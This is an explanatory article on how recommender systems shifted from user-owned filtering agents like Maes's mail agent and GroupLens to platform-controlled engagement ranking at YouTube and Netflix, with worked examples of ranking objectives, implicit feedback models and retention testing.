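# From user-owned filtering agents to platform-controlled engagement ranking

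## Filtering agents of the 1990s and whom a recommender serves

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, and in what order, when there are more than that person could look through. Video sites, online shops and social networks depend on such software today, and the company that runs the service normally decides what the software is designed to achieve. In the early 1990s, several researchers instead imagined a program that belonged to the reader, learned the reader's tastes, and sorted incoming mail and news on the reader's behalf. This was partly an ideal even then, because some of the best-known early services stored all their users' preferences on one central machine.

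Much of the overload came from Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion boards ("newsgroups") that copied every message from computer to computer with no central operator. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, cited counts of more than 8,000 newsgroups and over 100 megabytes of traffic a day, and wrote that almost everyone complained about how little of it was worth reading. Readers could use a "kill file", a list of authors and subject lines for their news-reading program to hide, but many found it too cumbersome to bother with. Still, a kill file belonged to the reader and hid only what the reader had listed.

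### Maes's proposal

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, argued for something more capable in a July 1994 article, "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload". Her summary, which the Elon/Pew Predictions Database reproduces, compares the agent to a "personal assistant" that learns from its user and from other users' agents. *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on the article, lists four ways the agent learns: watching and imitating the user, taking positive and negative feedback, accepting explicit instructions, and asking other agents for advice. Maes's group had prototypes for handling email, scheduling meetings, filtering Usenet news and picking books or music.

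*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a mail agent that stored each message together with what the user did with it, such as filing it in a certain folder. The agent recorded the sender, the people copied in, the keywords in the subject line and a few other features. When a new message arrived, it measured the message's distance from every stored one, giving more weight to features that had correlated with the user's past actions. It then scored the actions the user had taken on the closest few messages (five, for example) and chose the one with the highest score. It also computed a confidence level, which was lower when the user had handled those messages differently from one another.

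The agent compared its confidence with two thresholds, which the user set separately for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold it suggested the action, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acted without asking. The user could therefore require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. The agent could produce a report of everything it had done without asking, and the user could review it and forbid the agent to repeat an action. The agent also treated it as a correction when the user ignored a suggestion and did something else. The user could also train the agent on a made-up message. Because the agent worked from stored examples, it could explain a suggestion by pointing to the earlier messages that resembled the new one.

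A new agent has no examples, though, so it can ask other users' agents for help. In the popular article *Intelligent Software*, Maes described a mail agent that asks other agents about an unfamiliar kind of message and learns that people usually read mail addressed to them personally before mail sent to a list.

Economists would call the user of such an agent its *principal*, the party whose interests the agent exists to serve. They usually worry that an agent knows things the principal does not and may not act in the principal's best interests. In *Computational Agents to Support Cooperative Work*, Crowston and Malone (1988) brought the term into software design. They thought programs might be less prone to this problem than people, since computers "have no inherent interests of their own". Their guideline was that the user should usually be the principal. They allowed for exceptions because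 in some workplaces an employee uses a program, and both the employee and the program work for the manager. A program without interests of its own serves those of whoever sets its goals, who may not be the user.

A *user-owned agent* is filtering software that the user controls and can inspect, replace or take elsewhere. The mail agent came fairly close to this, at least in inspection and control.

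### Collaborative filtering and GroupLens

*Collaborative filtering* predicts what a person will like from the ratings or behaviour of people with similar tastes. Resnick and Varian (1997), in *Recommender Systems*, credit the phrase to the developers of Tapestry, an earlier system in which readers had to know for themselves whose opinions to trust. GroupLens, a Usenet filter built by researchers at MIT and the University of Minnesota, worked that out automatically with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how far two people's past ratings moved together. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, a reader called Ken has a correlation of +1 with Meg, 0 with Nan, and a negative correlation with Lee. Meg rates a new article highly and Lee rates it low. Both ratings raise Ken's predicted rating, because he tends to like what Lee dislikes. The same two ratings produce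 a lower prediction for Nan, 3.75 out of 5, because she had partly agreed with Lee before. The software does not need to analyse the article's text.

GroupLens is the clearest early design for preventing any one operator from controlling this technique. After reading an article, the user rated it from 1 to 5. The news reader (the program for displaying Usenet) sent the rating, under a pseudonym, to a rating server called a "Better Bit Bureau". The server put a session's ratings in an ordinary Usenet message and posted it to a newsgroup reserved for ratings, and Usenet carried the message to every other server. Each server computed predictions for its own users and sent them to their news readers.

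Anyone could write a new rating server or adapt another news reader, as long as the software followed the published message formats. Users could also connect to a distant server without asking their local server's administrator. In principle, a person who distrusted one server's predictions could switch to another that had the same pool of ratings. The news reader controlled how the predictions were displayed. Of the three news readers that the team modified, one left articles in their order of arrival and added a column of predicted scores, while another moved the discussions with the best predictions to the top. Because separate programs predicted scores and ordered articles, the user could replace either one.

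It is hard to say how much of this freedom people would have used. The pilot test at Minnesota had four participants, and at the time of the 1994 paper the team had set up only two rating servers, which differed slightly. A later account of the project, *GroupLens* (1997), reports that users were extremely reluctant to change their news-reading programs, so the designers had to work inside the existing ones. Openness also added network traffic. Resnick and colleagues estimated that 10,000 people rating 100 articles a day would generate 100 megabytes of ratings daily, about as much as all of Usenet, and a million people would generate 10 gigabytes. They suggested splitting servers into clusters that shared ratings only among themselves, though one central server would have avoided the problem.

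Maes's own group built a centralized system. *Social Information Filtering* (Shardanand and Maes, 1995) describes Ringo, a music recommender that opened to the public in July 1994 and later became HOMR. A new user received a list of 125 artists by e-mail and rated the familiar ones from 1 ("Pass the earplugs") to 7. The ratings went to a server at MIT, which processed its mail once an hour and replied with recommendations. By September, Ringo had 2,100 users.

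It worked reasonably well. The researchers hid a fifth of the ratings given by 1,000 users and tried to predict them. Guessing each artist's average score missed by 1.3 points on average, and by 1.8 points for the artists people loved or hated, which are the ones that matter. The best version of collaborative filtering reduced those errors to 1.1 and 1.2, and could make a prediction for 91% of the hidden ratings.

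Ringo was not user-owned by the definition above, because its users could not inspect the other profiles behind a recommendation or run the service elsewhere. Yet MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (1995) presented HOMR as one of the group's agents, alongside the mail agent and the news filter. People at the time used "agent" for both a program that worked for a single user and a service that stored the tastes of thousands of users.

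### What a ranking aims for

Ringo and GroupLens both ran on *explicit feedback*, judgements that users give deliberately, such as star ratings, thumbs or survey answers. They therefore depended on users being willing to rate items. Resnick and colleagues saw that readers gain by rating honestly, since false ratings spoil their own predictions, but gain nothing by rating first and do better to wait for others. Their small pilot test showed this problem when four participants were supposed to share the work of reading a busy film newsgroup. None was willing to read a quarter of it, and the group quickly dropped out of the test.

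*Implicit feedback* is behaviour read as a sign of preference, such as a click, a play or minutes spent. It takes no effort from the user. GroupLens already logged the seconds a reader spent on each article, though its servers did not use the figure, and later platforms built their predictions on such data. But implicit feedback can mislead. In *Intelligence Augmentation*, an interview with the editor John Brockman, Maes (1998) suggested that a news agent might ask its user, "Was this something that you didn't like even though you read it?" The answer would be a *stated preference*, what a person says they want, and it may contradict what the reading time suggests. Maes's popular article raises a harder version of the problem, which owning the agent does not settle for the user: whether agents should automate their owners' bad habits or teach better ones, "and if so, who defines 'better'?"

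Feedback is evidence that a system uses to pursue its *ranking objective*, the quantity its designers tell it to maximize. The same feedback can serve very different objectives. For instance, time spent reading can help estimate how much a person will like an article, but designers can also make reading time itself the objective. Maximizing reading time is a form of *engagement ranking*, which orders items by how much user activity (clicks, comments, time) the system expects them to produce.

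Suppose a video service has room to recommend three items to one viewer, and has made these predictions. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Predicted rating | Predicted minutes of use | Predicted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 4.6 stars | 18 | 1 cent |
| Prank compilation | 3.4 stars | 55 | 3 cents |
| Gadget showcase | 2.9 stars | 12 | 9 cents |

Ranking by predicted rating puts the documentary first, then the pranks, then the gadgets. Ranking by minutes puts the pranks first, then the documentary, then the gadgets. Ranking by revenue puts the gadgets first and the documentary last. All three lists are personalised and use the same predictions about the same viewer. More accurate predictions would not make the lists more alike, because each is sorted by a different column.

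Services often mix objectives. Suppose the score is minutes plus *w* times cents, where *w* is the number of minutes the company would trade for one cent. With *w* = 1, the pranks score 58, the gadgets 21 and the documentary 19, so the item this viewer would rate highest already ranks last. Once *w* passes about 7.2, the gadgets overtake the pranks as well. The company can switch between these lists by changing one number on its own computers, and the viewer, who sees one list at a time, has no direct way to notice.

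Ranking by any of the three columns could serve the viewer or the company. A company that depends on subscriptions may rank by predicted rating because satisfied customers stay, and a viewer who wants to pass an hour may be well served by the pranks. The objective is the quantity used for ranking, so it doesn't by itself identify the principal, the party the recommender serves. Identifying the principal requires some knowledge of why the company chose that quantity and what it does when its interest and the viewer's diverge.

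### Data, objective and payer

Brockman put the worry about principals to Maes directly. He contrasted university research with the companies that would use the technology to sell things, and said that unless people configured and controlled their own agents, they would be "served by an agent of a search engine company or a bookselling company". Maes replied that the information an agent holds about its user is "yours and only yours", and pointed to a proposed standard for profiles that people could carry from site to site, though the standard was never widely adopted. Her reply addresses who holds the data, but not who controls the agent. A person could keep a private profile, release just the parts a bookshop needs, and still get back a list that the bookshop had sorted by profit.

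A recommender can also serve its users when its operator holds their data, as Ringo did. MIT held all the ratings, and the researchers chose the objective without consulting anybody, but they chose how much the user would enjoy listening. Users could even ask for a list of artists they would hate, which a record shop has little reason to provide. The location of the data and the choice of objective are therefore separate matters, and they changed at different times on later services.

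Who pays for a recommender can also affect whom it serves. The National Science Foundation and a Media Lab research consortium sponsored Ringo, and neither needed the recommendations to sell records. Maes and several students then founded Firefly, which sold the technique to websites such as Barnes & Noble's. In the 1998 interview, Maes argued that a shop that remembers its customers and suggests books they want will earn their loyalty. That is a decent reason to expect good recommendations from a shop, as long as loyalty is worth more to it than what it could make by recommending something else.

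Outsiders can also pay to influence an agent. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who disliked the idea of agents, warned in *Agents of Alienation* that if people came to see the world through them, advertising would turn into "the art of controlling agents, through bribing, hacking, whatever". On that view, even an agent that began by serving its user would attract money from everyone who wanted the user's attention. Shardanand and Maes closed their 1995 paper by admitting that they had not begun to explore the social and economic implications of systems like Ringo. Decades later, Maes told Johnson, in *Intelligent Agent. How Pattie Maes almost invented social media*, that the group had been "a little bit naive" about how people would use such systems in the long run.

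## YouTube: from star ratings to watch time

Ringo could recommend nothing until a user had rated some artists. YouTube, Google's video site, did not depend on ratings in this way, because people watched videos whether or not they rated them. YouTube had a five-star scale, and in September 2009 the company published a chart of how viewers used it. According to YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings*, the overwhelming majority of videos had five stars. One star came a very distant second, and The AppsLab's *What's the Best Way to Collect Ratings?* (2009), a blog post from the same week, called the use of two, three and four stars negligible.

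YouTube's explanation was that "great videos prompt action; anything less prompts indifference." Suppose that 1,000 people watch a video, 45 give it five stars, 5 give it one, and the other 950 don't rate it. Its average is 4.6. If 450 viewers gave a second video five stars and 50 gave it one, its average would also be 4.6, although ten times as many people loved it. YouTube's actual average was 4.6, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by SmartCompany, and other sites' averages were nearly as high.

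On 31 March 2010 YouTube replaced the stars with "like" and "dislike" buttons, a change that its *New video page launches for all users* (2010) presents as a simplification. According to eWeek, product manager Shiva Rajaraman told reporters that viewers had given more than 90% of videos five stars and most of the rest one star, so the rankings "really didn't mean that much". Gruber (2017), a technology blogger who defended Netflix's later switch to thumbs, acknowledged that some people choose their stars carefully, but cited YouTube's chart as evidence that most do not.

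Thumbs suited the way people already rated, but they still recorded only the opinions of people who pressed them. In InternetNews' *YouTube Gets a New, Less Cluttered Look*, the YouTube engineer Igor Kofman said the site had many other ways to measure popularity, such as time spent watching. For commercial reasons, YouTube also wanted the redesign to lengthen the average session, which was about 15 minutes, so it gave the whole right-hand side of the page to suggestions for the next video. Rajaraman said "we don't have to ask you" because viewers showed what they liked by what they came to watch.

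### Why behaviour displaced ratings

Viewing records grow with every play and cover the many people who never rate anything as well as the few who do. Volkovs and Yu point out in *Effective Latent Models for Binary Feedback in Recommender Systems* that such data is also cheaper to collect and far more plentiful than ratings. Interpreting it is harder, since there is no agreed way to convert minutes watched into stars.

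In 2008 Hu, Koren and Volinsky proposed a solution in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, which they had developed while building a recommender for a digital television service. They had four weeks of channel records from about 300,000 set-top boxes and no way to ask viewers for ratings. They argued that a star rating measures how much a person likes something, whereas the amount of use mainly indicates how sure we can be that they like it at all. For example, someone may watch a favourite film once and a decent series every week.

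So they split each observation into two numbers. Let *r* be how much of a show a person has watched, so 0.7 means 70% of it and 2 means two full viewings. The *preference* *p* is 1 if *r* is above zero and 0 otherwise. The *confidence* in that preference is *c* = 1 + α*r*, where the constant α sets how fast confidence grows with *r*. They found that α = 40 worked well.

The model then gives every person a list of numbers, *x*, and every show a list of the same length, *y*. To predict a preference, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With lists of only two numbers, a person at (0.8, 0.2) and a show at (0.7, 0.2) give 0.56 + 0.04 = 0.6. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. The software looks for the lists that make the following total as small as possible:

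loss = Σ *c* (*p* − *x*·*y*)² + λ (Σ‖*x*‖² + Σ‖*y*‖²)

The first sum adds up the squared errors for every pairing of a person with a show, each multiplied by its confidence. The second part penalises large entries to keep the model from fitting noise in the data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Here are the errors for three shows if the model predicts 0.6 for each.

| Show | *r* | *p* | *c* = 1 + 40*r* | Weighted squared error |
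|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched twice | 2 | 1 | 81 | 81 × 0.4² = 12.96 |
| Watched for a tenth of its length | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 5 × 0.4² = 0.80 |
| Never watched | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 × 0.6² = 0.36 |

Raising all three predictions to 0.7 cuts the error for the twice-watched show by 5.67 and adds only 0.13 to the error for the show the person never watched. Training therefore puts much more weight on predicting the twice-watched show accurately and allows a fairly high prediction for the unwatched one. The model is designed this way because the person may never have heard of the unwatched show.

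The sum still has to include the unwatched shows, because every watched show has a preference of 1, and a model fitted to those alone could predict 1 for everything and make no errors. The television data covered about 17,000 shows, and the average box was used to watch only about 107 of them. The other 16,900 or so each carry little weight, but together they keep the predictions down. Including them meant summing over roughly five billion pairs. Hu and colleagues made this practical by holding the shows' lists fixed while solving for the people's, then swapping, usually for about ten rounds.

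They tested the model on the following week's viewing, leaving out shows a person had already watched. The model ranked all the shows for each person, and the researchers measured how far down the list the ones that person watched appeared. Random order would put them 50% of the way down on average. Ranking by popularity gave 16.46%, an older method based on similar shows gave 10.74%, and the largest version of the new model gave 8.35%. Much of the gain came from separating preference from confidence. At a fixed list length of 100, treating raw viewing as the preference gave 13.40%, using only the zeros and ones gave 10.49%, and adding confidence gave 8.56%.

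The model could also identify the past shows that had contributed most to a recommendation, much as Maes's mail agent could show similar messages. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited because it measures how well a model predicts what people will watch, while a recommender is supposed to find things people would otherwise have missed. They saw no way to evaluate that without in-depth user studies and surveys.

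### From clicks to minutes

YouTube also ranked videos by user behaviour, at first by clicks. In March 2012 it changed its suggestions to favour videos that increased the total time a viewer spent on the site, counting the next video and those watched after it. That August, YouTube told video makers that its search and suggestions had been "designed to drive views", which rewarded videos that attracted clicks and then disappointed people, such as those with cleavage in the preview image. In October it extended the watch-time principle to search.

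Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the recommender, explained the change to Businessworld by saying that people's time is precious to them, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, YouTube must be providing more value. The company accepted an immediate drop in views, 20% according to YouTube's own history of its recommender. Viewing time rose immediately, according to the August post, which gave no figure.

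The post also said that more viewing would bring video makers more revenue and help YouTube compete with television. YouTube's own income also depended on viewing time, since longer viewing creates more advertising slots, as Arab News explained in a 2017 report. The new objective was probably an improvement for viewers tired of misleading thumbnails, too. Because their interests aligned with the company's, the switch can't show which of them was the principal.

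In 2016 the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin described YouTube's recommendation system, in which one neural network picks a manageable set of candidates from the whole catalogue and another ranks them. A PyImageSearch tutorial on the paper (2023) explains that the first network counts each completed video as a positive example. This network also takes the age of each training example as an input. When recommending videos, the system sets that age to zero, which raises its predictions for recent videos.

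The ranking network has to predict minutes, and its designers adapted a method normally used to predict yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary *logistic regression* estimates the odds of a click, meaning the number of clicks divided by the number of times people saw the video and did not click. The YouTube version counts each click once for every unit of time watched and each non-click once. An appendix to *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) shows why the resulting odds come close to expected watch time. If the site shows a video *N* times and *k* people click, then

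odds = (total watch time) / (*N* − *k*) = (average watch time per showing) / (1 − *k*/*N*)

On YouTube the click rate *k*/*N* is around 0.01, so the divisor is about 0.99 and hardly changes the answer.

In a hypothetical example, the site shows two videos 1,000 times each. Ten people click on a cookery lesson and watch for five minutes each, a total of 50 minutes. Fifty people click on a misleading celebrity clip and leave after half a minute, a total of 25 minutes. Ranking by clicks puts the clip first, by 50 to 10. Ranking by weighted odds puts the lesson first, because its odds are 50/990, or 0.0505, and the clip's are 25/950, or 0.0263. These odds are close to the true averages of 0.050 and 0.025 minutes watched per showing. In practice, the network estimates watch time separately for each viewer and video, using data about both.

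### What a viewing record leaves out

A person can give a video one star to show they disliked it, but a viewing record doesn't show why someone did not watch a show. They may have disliked the look of it, been out, or been watching something else at the time. Hu and colleagues allowed for this by assigning low confidence to unwatched shows, but they used the same level for all of them, whatever the reason.

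Long viewing is ambiguous as well. Hu and colleagues noticed that televisions often stayed on one channel for hours, perhaps with the viewer asleep, so they halved the weight of the third show after a change of channel and reduced the weight of the fifth to almost nothing. In online video, watch time also depends on the video's length. Someone who gives up ten minutes into an hour-long lecture has spent more time on it than on a four-minute song played to the end. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) treats a user's interest as a quantity the system never observes, and shows that a model fitted directly to watch time will not generally recover it.

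The record also depends on what the system showed. A video that it rarely recommends collects few views, so a model trained on those views has little basis for recommending it. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2026), a set of notes on the 2016 paper, discusses this loop and the paper's remedy of training on all views, including those of videos embedded in other websites, not just those that followed a recommendation. The remedy must have become weaker as recommendations took over. Recommendations accounted for 40% of viewing time in early 2014 and 70% by late 2017, according to the company's figures in Arab News, so by then most of the viewing the system could learn from came from its own recommendations.

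### The return of asking

YouTube's engineers came to doubt Goodrow's view that time spent watching equalled value. Jim McFadden, an engineer there, described watching a fine commencement speech and realising that "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this." The company began surveying viewers. The surveys went to nearly 10% of users, and one version asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". Arab News reported that the recommender began using the survey data in January 2017, though a spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the change of focus dated from 2016.

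According to YouTube's history, time counts as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars in a survey. Most people never answer one, so YouTube trained a model on the responses to predict how other viewers would have answered, and it checks the predictions against responses left out of the training. The surveys avoid some of the problems with the old star ratings, because YouTube asks about particular videos instead of waiting for enthusiasts to volunteer. But people still choose whether to answer, and for most views the "survey response" used in the ranking is a prediction based largely on behaviour.

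YouTube kept watch time as an aim alongside the surveys. In 2017 Arab News still described maximising viewing time as YouTube's chief goal, and the Fortune report two years later named total time on the site and "quality watch time" as two new internal measures. More recently a YouTube director, whom PPC Land identifies as Beaupré, said the objective was long-term user value, judged by whether people come back and feel that the site delivered value, and that no single metric indicates this. That aim is more careful than maximising minutes, but outsiders can't easily check it. As of the 2017 report, the company released no satisfaction data on individual videos.

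Satisfaction is also a flawed measure, as YouTube acknowledged from the beginning. If viewers love a video claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, their survey answers help promote it. In 2019 YouTube started demoting such "borderline" videos regardless of what viewers thought of them, and it reports that Americans' watch time on them from recommendations (excluding channels they subscribed to) fell by 70%. The company overrode both what viewers watched and what they said they liked for what it considered the good of viewers and society. It also said that advertisers disliked these videos.

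### Whether the buttons work

A viewer who wants different recommendations can press "dislike", "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel". According to Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, YouTube says people can control their recommendations through its feedback tools. In 2022 Mozilla tested whether such buttons work. Since 2019 it had been collecting complaints from people who kept seeing unwanted videos after following YouTube's instructions for avoiding them.

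Mozilla recommended that YouTube give this feedback more weight, arguing that viewing is a poor guide to what people want to see next. Participants told the researchers about guilty pleasures, clickbait, and videos they had opened by accident. A system that learns mainly from viewing will count all these views as signs of interest unless the viewer's objection outweighs them.

A separate audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), suggests where the buttons fall short. Its simulated users first watched videos on a topic and then tried to get rid of it. Neither step had much effect on the suggestions beside a playing video, probably because, according to YouTube's help page, those suggestions depend mainly on the video currently playing, whereas the homepage relies primarily on watch history.

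The audit also included a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Most of those who did know had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated it somewhat effective, at 3.42 out of 5. According to YouTube's help page, pressing the button "helps to inform" what the system avoids, so it is only one more signal used in the ranking. Earlier filters gave users more direct control. An entry in a Usenet kill file hid every message that matched it, and a user of Maes's mail agent could forbid an action outright.

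### Describing a feed in words

In late 2025 YouTube began testing a way for users to say more directly what they wanted to watch. Selected users saw a "Your Custom Feed" button beside the Home tab and could type requests to an AI chatbot. Keverenge (2026), in *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*, presents this as a fix for the familiar annoyance of watching one woodworking video and then finding the homepage full of them. YouTube announced the full feature in September 2026 and began releasing it in the United States in October.

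A viewer describes a topic, a type of video or a mood, and YouTube saves the result as a separate feed and keeps adding new videos to it. Viewers can keep three feeds for free, or eight with YouTube Premium, according to *YouTube's latest trick lets you build a custom feed* (Sharma, 2026). A request expires after 30 days without use. The feature works only in English, for signed-in viewers aged 13 or over. They must also have their search history switched on, according to *YouTube Adds Custom Feeds as It Updates Mobile Home Navigation* (EconoTimes, 2026). In late November, *Want more control over your YouTube homepage?* (Carson, 2026) recommended the feature to readers as a way to get exactly what they want on the homepage.

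This is closer to the explicit instructions that Maes's agents accepted than anything else in YouTube's history. Viewers can also use a sentence to express things that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down cannot, such as wanting to see less of something they reliably click on. The feed is still not a user-owned agent, because YouTube interprets the request and chooses the videos, and the viewer cannot take the feed to another site.

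Rijo (2026), in *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*, reported in October that YouTube was still tracking how custom feeds affect video makers' views and revenue. Those figures will not show whether viewers are happier with what they watch. YouTube could find that out by using its existing satisfaction surveys to compare people who have custom feeds with similar people who do not.

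## Netflix: from predicting ratings to keeping subscribers

Longer viewing brought YouTube more advertising revenue, so it is hard to tell whether the site switched from ranking by ratings to ranking by behaviour for its viewers' benefit or its own. Netflix is a useful comparison because it made the same change in roughly the same years but had no advertising tier until 2022. It began by renting DVDs by post and later streamed films and series for a monthly fee.

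### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for software that could predict its members' ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that some 480,000 members had given to 17,770 films. Teams predicted 2.8 million ratings that Netflix had held back. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a contestant's account, explains that Netflix posted scores for one part of these ratings (the "quiz set") on a public leaderboard. It kept the scores for the rest (the "test set") secret and used them to decide the winner.

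The contest measured accuracy by *root-mean-square error*, or RMSE. To compute it, take the difference between each predicted and actual rating, square it, average the squares, and take the square root:

RMSE = √( Σ (predicted − actual)² / *n* )

Suppose two programs each predict four ratings. The first is off by one star on three of them and right on the fourth, so its RMSE is √(3/4), or 0.87. The second is right on three and off by three stars on the fourth, so its RMSE is √(9/4), or 1.5. Both are off by three stars in total, but squaring the errors gives one large error more weight than three small ones.

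Predicting each film's average rating for every user gave an RMSE of 1.0540 on the quiz set, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012). Cinematch scored 0.9514 there and 0.9525 on the test set. Its personalisation had therefore reduced the error by about a tenth of a star, and the prize required a further reduction of nearly the same size. The team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won in 2009 with a test score of 0.8567, a 10.06% improvement on Cinematch.

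By then Netflix was already using two methods from the contest. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), an account from inside the company, describes how a team won an interim prize after one year by combining 107 algorithms, and gave Netflix the code. Netflix chose the best two. One was matrix factorization, which represents each person and each film by a list of numbers, as in the television model that Hu and colleagues built. It had an RMSE of 0.8914. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, which scored 0.8990. A weighted combination of them reached 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch. Netflix's engineers adapted both methods to handle more than 5 billion ratings and to include new ones as members added them.

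Netflix never deployed all of the final winning entry, which blended hundreds of models. It evaluated some of the new methods, but the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. There may not have been much accuracy left to gain, because people's ratings vary in ways that no program could predict. Amatriain notes that the resulting limit on accuracy was fairly close to the prize threshold. Netflix had also begun to doubt that predicting star ratings was the right problem to solve.

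### Ordering a page

When Netflix sent out DVDs by post, a star rating was the main evidence that a member had watched one. Streaming let the company record what people played, when, on what device and where they stopped, so it could tell that someone had given up on a film after ten minutes even if they never rated it. It could also see which recommendations they had passed over (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015, *The Netflix Recommender System*).

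Netflix also had to arrange a whole page. The homepage had about 40 rows with up to 75 titles in each, but a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. Different kinds of rows used different algorithms to order their titles. The one for "Continue Watching" estimated whether a member meant to resume a title, based on where they had stopped, how long ago, and what they had watched since. Another algorithm chose and ordered the rows. It was designed to provide variety, because people often shared a profile and one person's mood could change from day to day.

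Predicted ratings alone made a poor ranking. They can favour obscure titles and leave out ones that a member would happily watch but not rate highly, according to Amatriain and Basilico (2012), in *Netflix Recommendations*. Popularity is a better guide to what people will play, but it gives everyone the same list. Amatriain's simplest ranking function combines the two:

score(*u*, *v*) = *w*₁ *p*(*v*) + *w*₂ *r*(*u*, *v*) + *b*

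Here *p*(*v*) is the popularity of video *v*, *r*(*u*, *v*) is user *u*'s predicted rating of it, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights. The constant *b* is added to every score, so it doesn't affect the order. In this invented example, popularity runs from 0 to 5, *w*₂ is 1 and *b* is 0.

| Title | Popularity | Predicted rating | Score if *w*₁ = 0.1 | Score if *w*₁ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess documentary | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
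| Heist comedy | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

The documentary ranks first when popularity has little weight, and the comedy overtakes it once *w*₁ passes about 0.27. Even at the higher weight, the ranking still depends on each member's predicted ratings. If a member's predicted rating for the comedy were only 2.9, the comedy would score 4.9 and the documentary would stay first.

Netflix could use a learning algorithm to find the weights from positive and negative examples in its records. If the positive examples are plays, and members usually play the comedy, the algorithm will raise *w*₁ until the comedy ranks first. The predicted rating is then used only to help predict what someone will play. Netflix's real rankings used many more inputs than the two in this example.

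### Why retention decided the tests

Netflix chose between algorithms by *A/B testing*, randomly giving different versions to different groups of members and comparing what they did. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt had little faith in customers' stated preferences or staff intuition. Customers asked for as much choice as possible, but a few compelling options worked better. Intuition failed when people compared two sets of titles similar to *House of Cards*. They thought one looked more relevant, partly because it included the original version of the series, but the other, which leaned towards popular titles, did better in the test.

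Netflix's main measure was *retention*, the share of members who kept their subscriptions. In 2015 its revenue came "exclusively" from monthly fees, and cancelling was easy. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt therefore thought maximising revenue was "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value members got from the service.

Retention is hard to measure precisely, though. Suppose that about half the members in each of two groups stay. By the usual statistical standard, the difference between the groups has to exceed

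1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

before Netflix can rule out chance, where *n* is the number of members in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.9 million members per group, and even a change that small required a very meaningful improvement in the product. Netflix therefore also compared the hours people watched, which correlated strongly with retention. Tests usually ran for two to six months. If retention rose without any increase in viewing, the team assumed it was chance and repeated the test, and the gain usually disappeared. That was sensible statistics, but an algorithm that satisfied members with fewer hours of viewing would probably have struggled to win.

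Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that the recommender influenced the choice of about 80% of hours streamed, and search accounted for the rest. They thought personalisation and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year by reducing cancellations, though they did not publish the calculation.

Much of that 80% would have happened anyway, because members would have found something else to watch. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) modelled the choices of two million American members and estimated that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 4% if it returned to matrix factorization. The model's predictions of how members switch between titles matched a separate randomised experiment fairly well (correlation 0.86). The researchers, most of them Netflix employees, declined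 to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to users.

### From stars to thumbs

Netflix replaced its five stars with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in 2017. Todd Yellin, its vice-president of product, told reporters that members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watch the silly films more often. According to Variety, he said ratings had become less important because "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important".

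Unlike YouTube's ratings, which were nearly all five stars, the ratings Yellin described did distinguish one kind of film from another, but they did not predict what people would watch. Both the ratings and the choices may have been sincere, since someone can think a documentary is the better film and still want to watch a silly one after work. They might also wish they watched more documentaries, and a system that learns mainly from what people watch won't help them do that.

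Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* gives another reason for replacing stars with thumbs. Many members thought their stars contributed to a public average, as they do on shopping sites, but Netflix used them to personalise suggestions. In tests, thumbs produced three times as many ratings as stars. This shows that people were more willing to use them, but a thumb carries less detail than a star rating, and the announcement gave no figure for whether recommendations improved. With the change, a thumbs-down removed the title from that member's homepage, which is more than YouTube promises for "Not interested".

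### How well a subscription aligns the interests

When Netflix sold only ad-free subscriptions, an extra hour of viewing earned it nothing directly. But members who felt the service wasted their evenings could cancel and stop paying, so Netflix had a better reason to care about satisfaction than a site that earns money from every extra minute people spend on it.

Advertising cannot fully explain the move away from ratings. Netflix made the same move because viewing data was plentiful and predicted what people would play better than ratings did. Advertising could still affect how a company uses those predictions.

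But retention is a crude measure of satisfaction. Members decide once a month whether to keep the whole service, including its price and catalogue. Somebody who stays for a single series, or forgets to cancel, counts the same as somebody delighted with every recommendation. The quality of recommendations mainly affects the decisions of members who were already close to leaving. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt hoped that satisfied members who weren't close to leaving would praise Netflix to their friends, but they had no reliable way to measure how a particular algorithm affected this.

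Hours watched have a different bias, towards long series. One good recommendation can lead to weeks of viewing if it is for a series with 60 hour-long episodes, compared with one evening for a film. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt said that counting hours gives "far too much credit" to long series, and that counting distinct titles may favour films too much. Netflix also competes for people's time. In 2017 a spokesperson told FactorDaily that its rivals for "a share of members' time and spending" included everything from video games to magazines.

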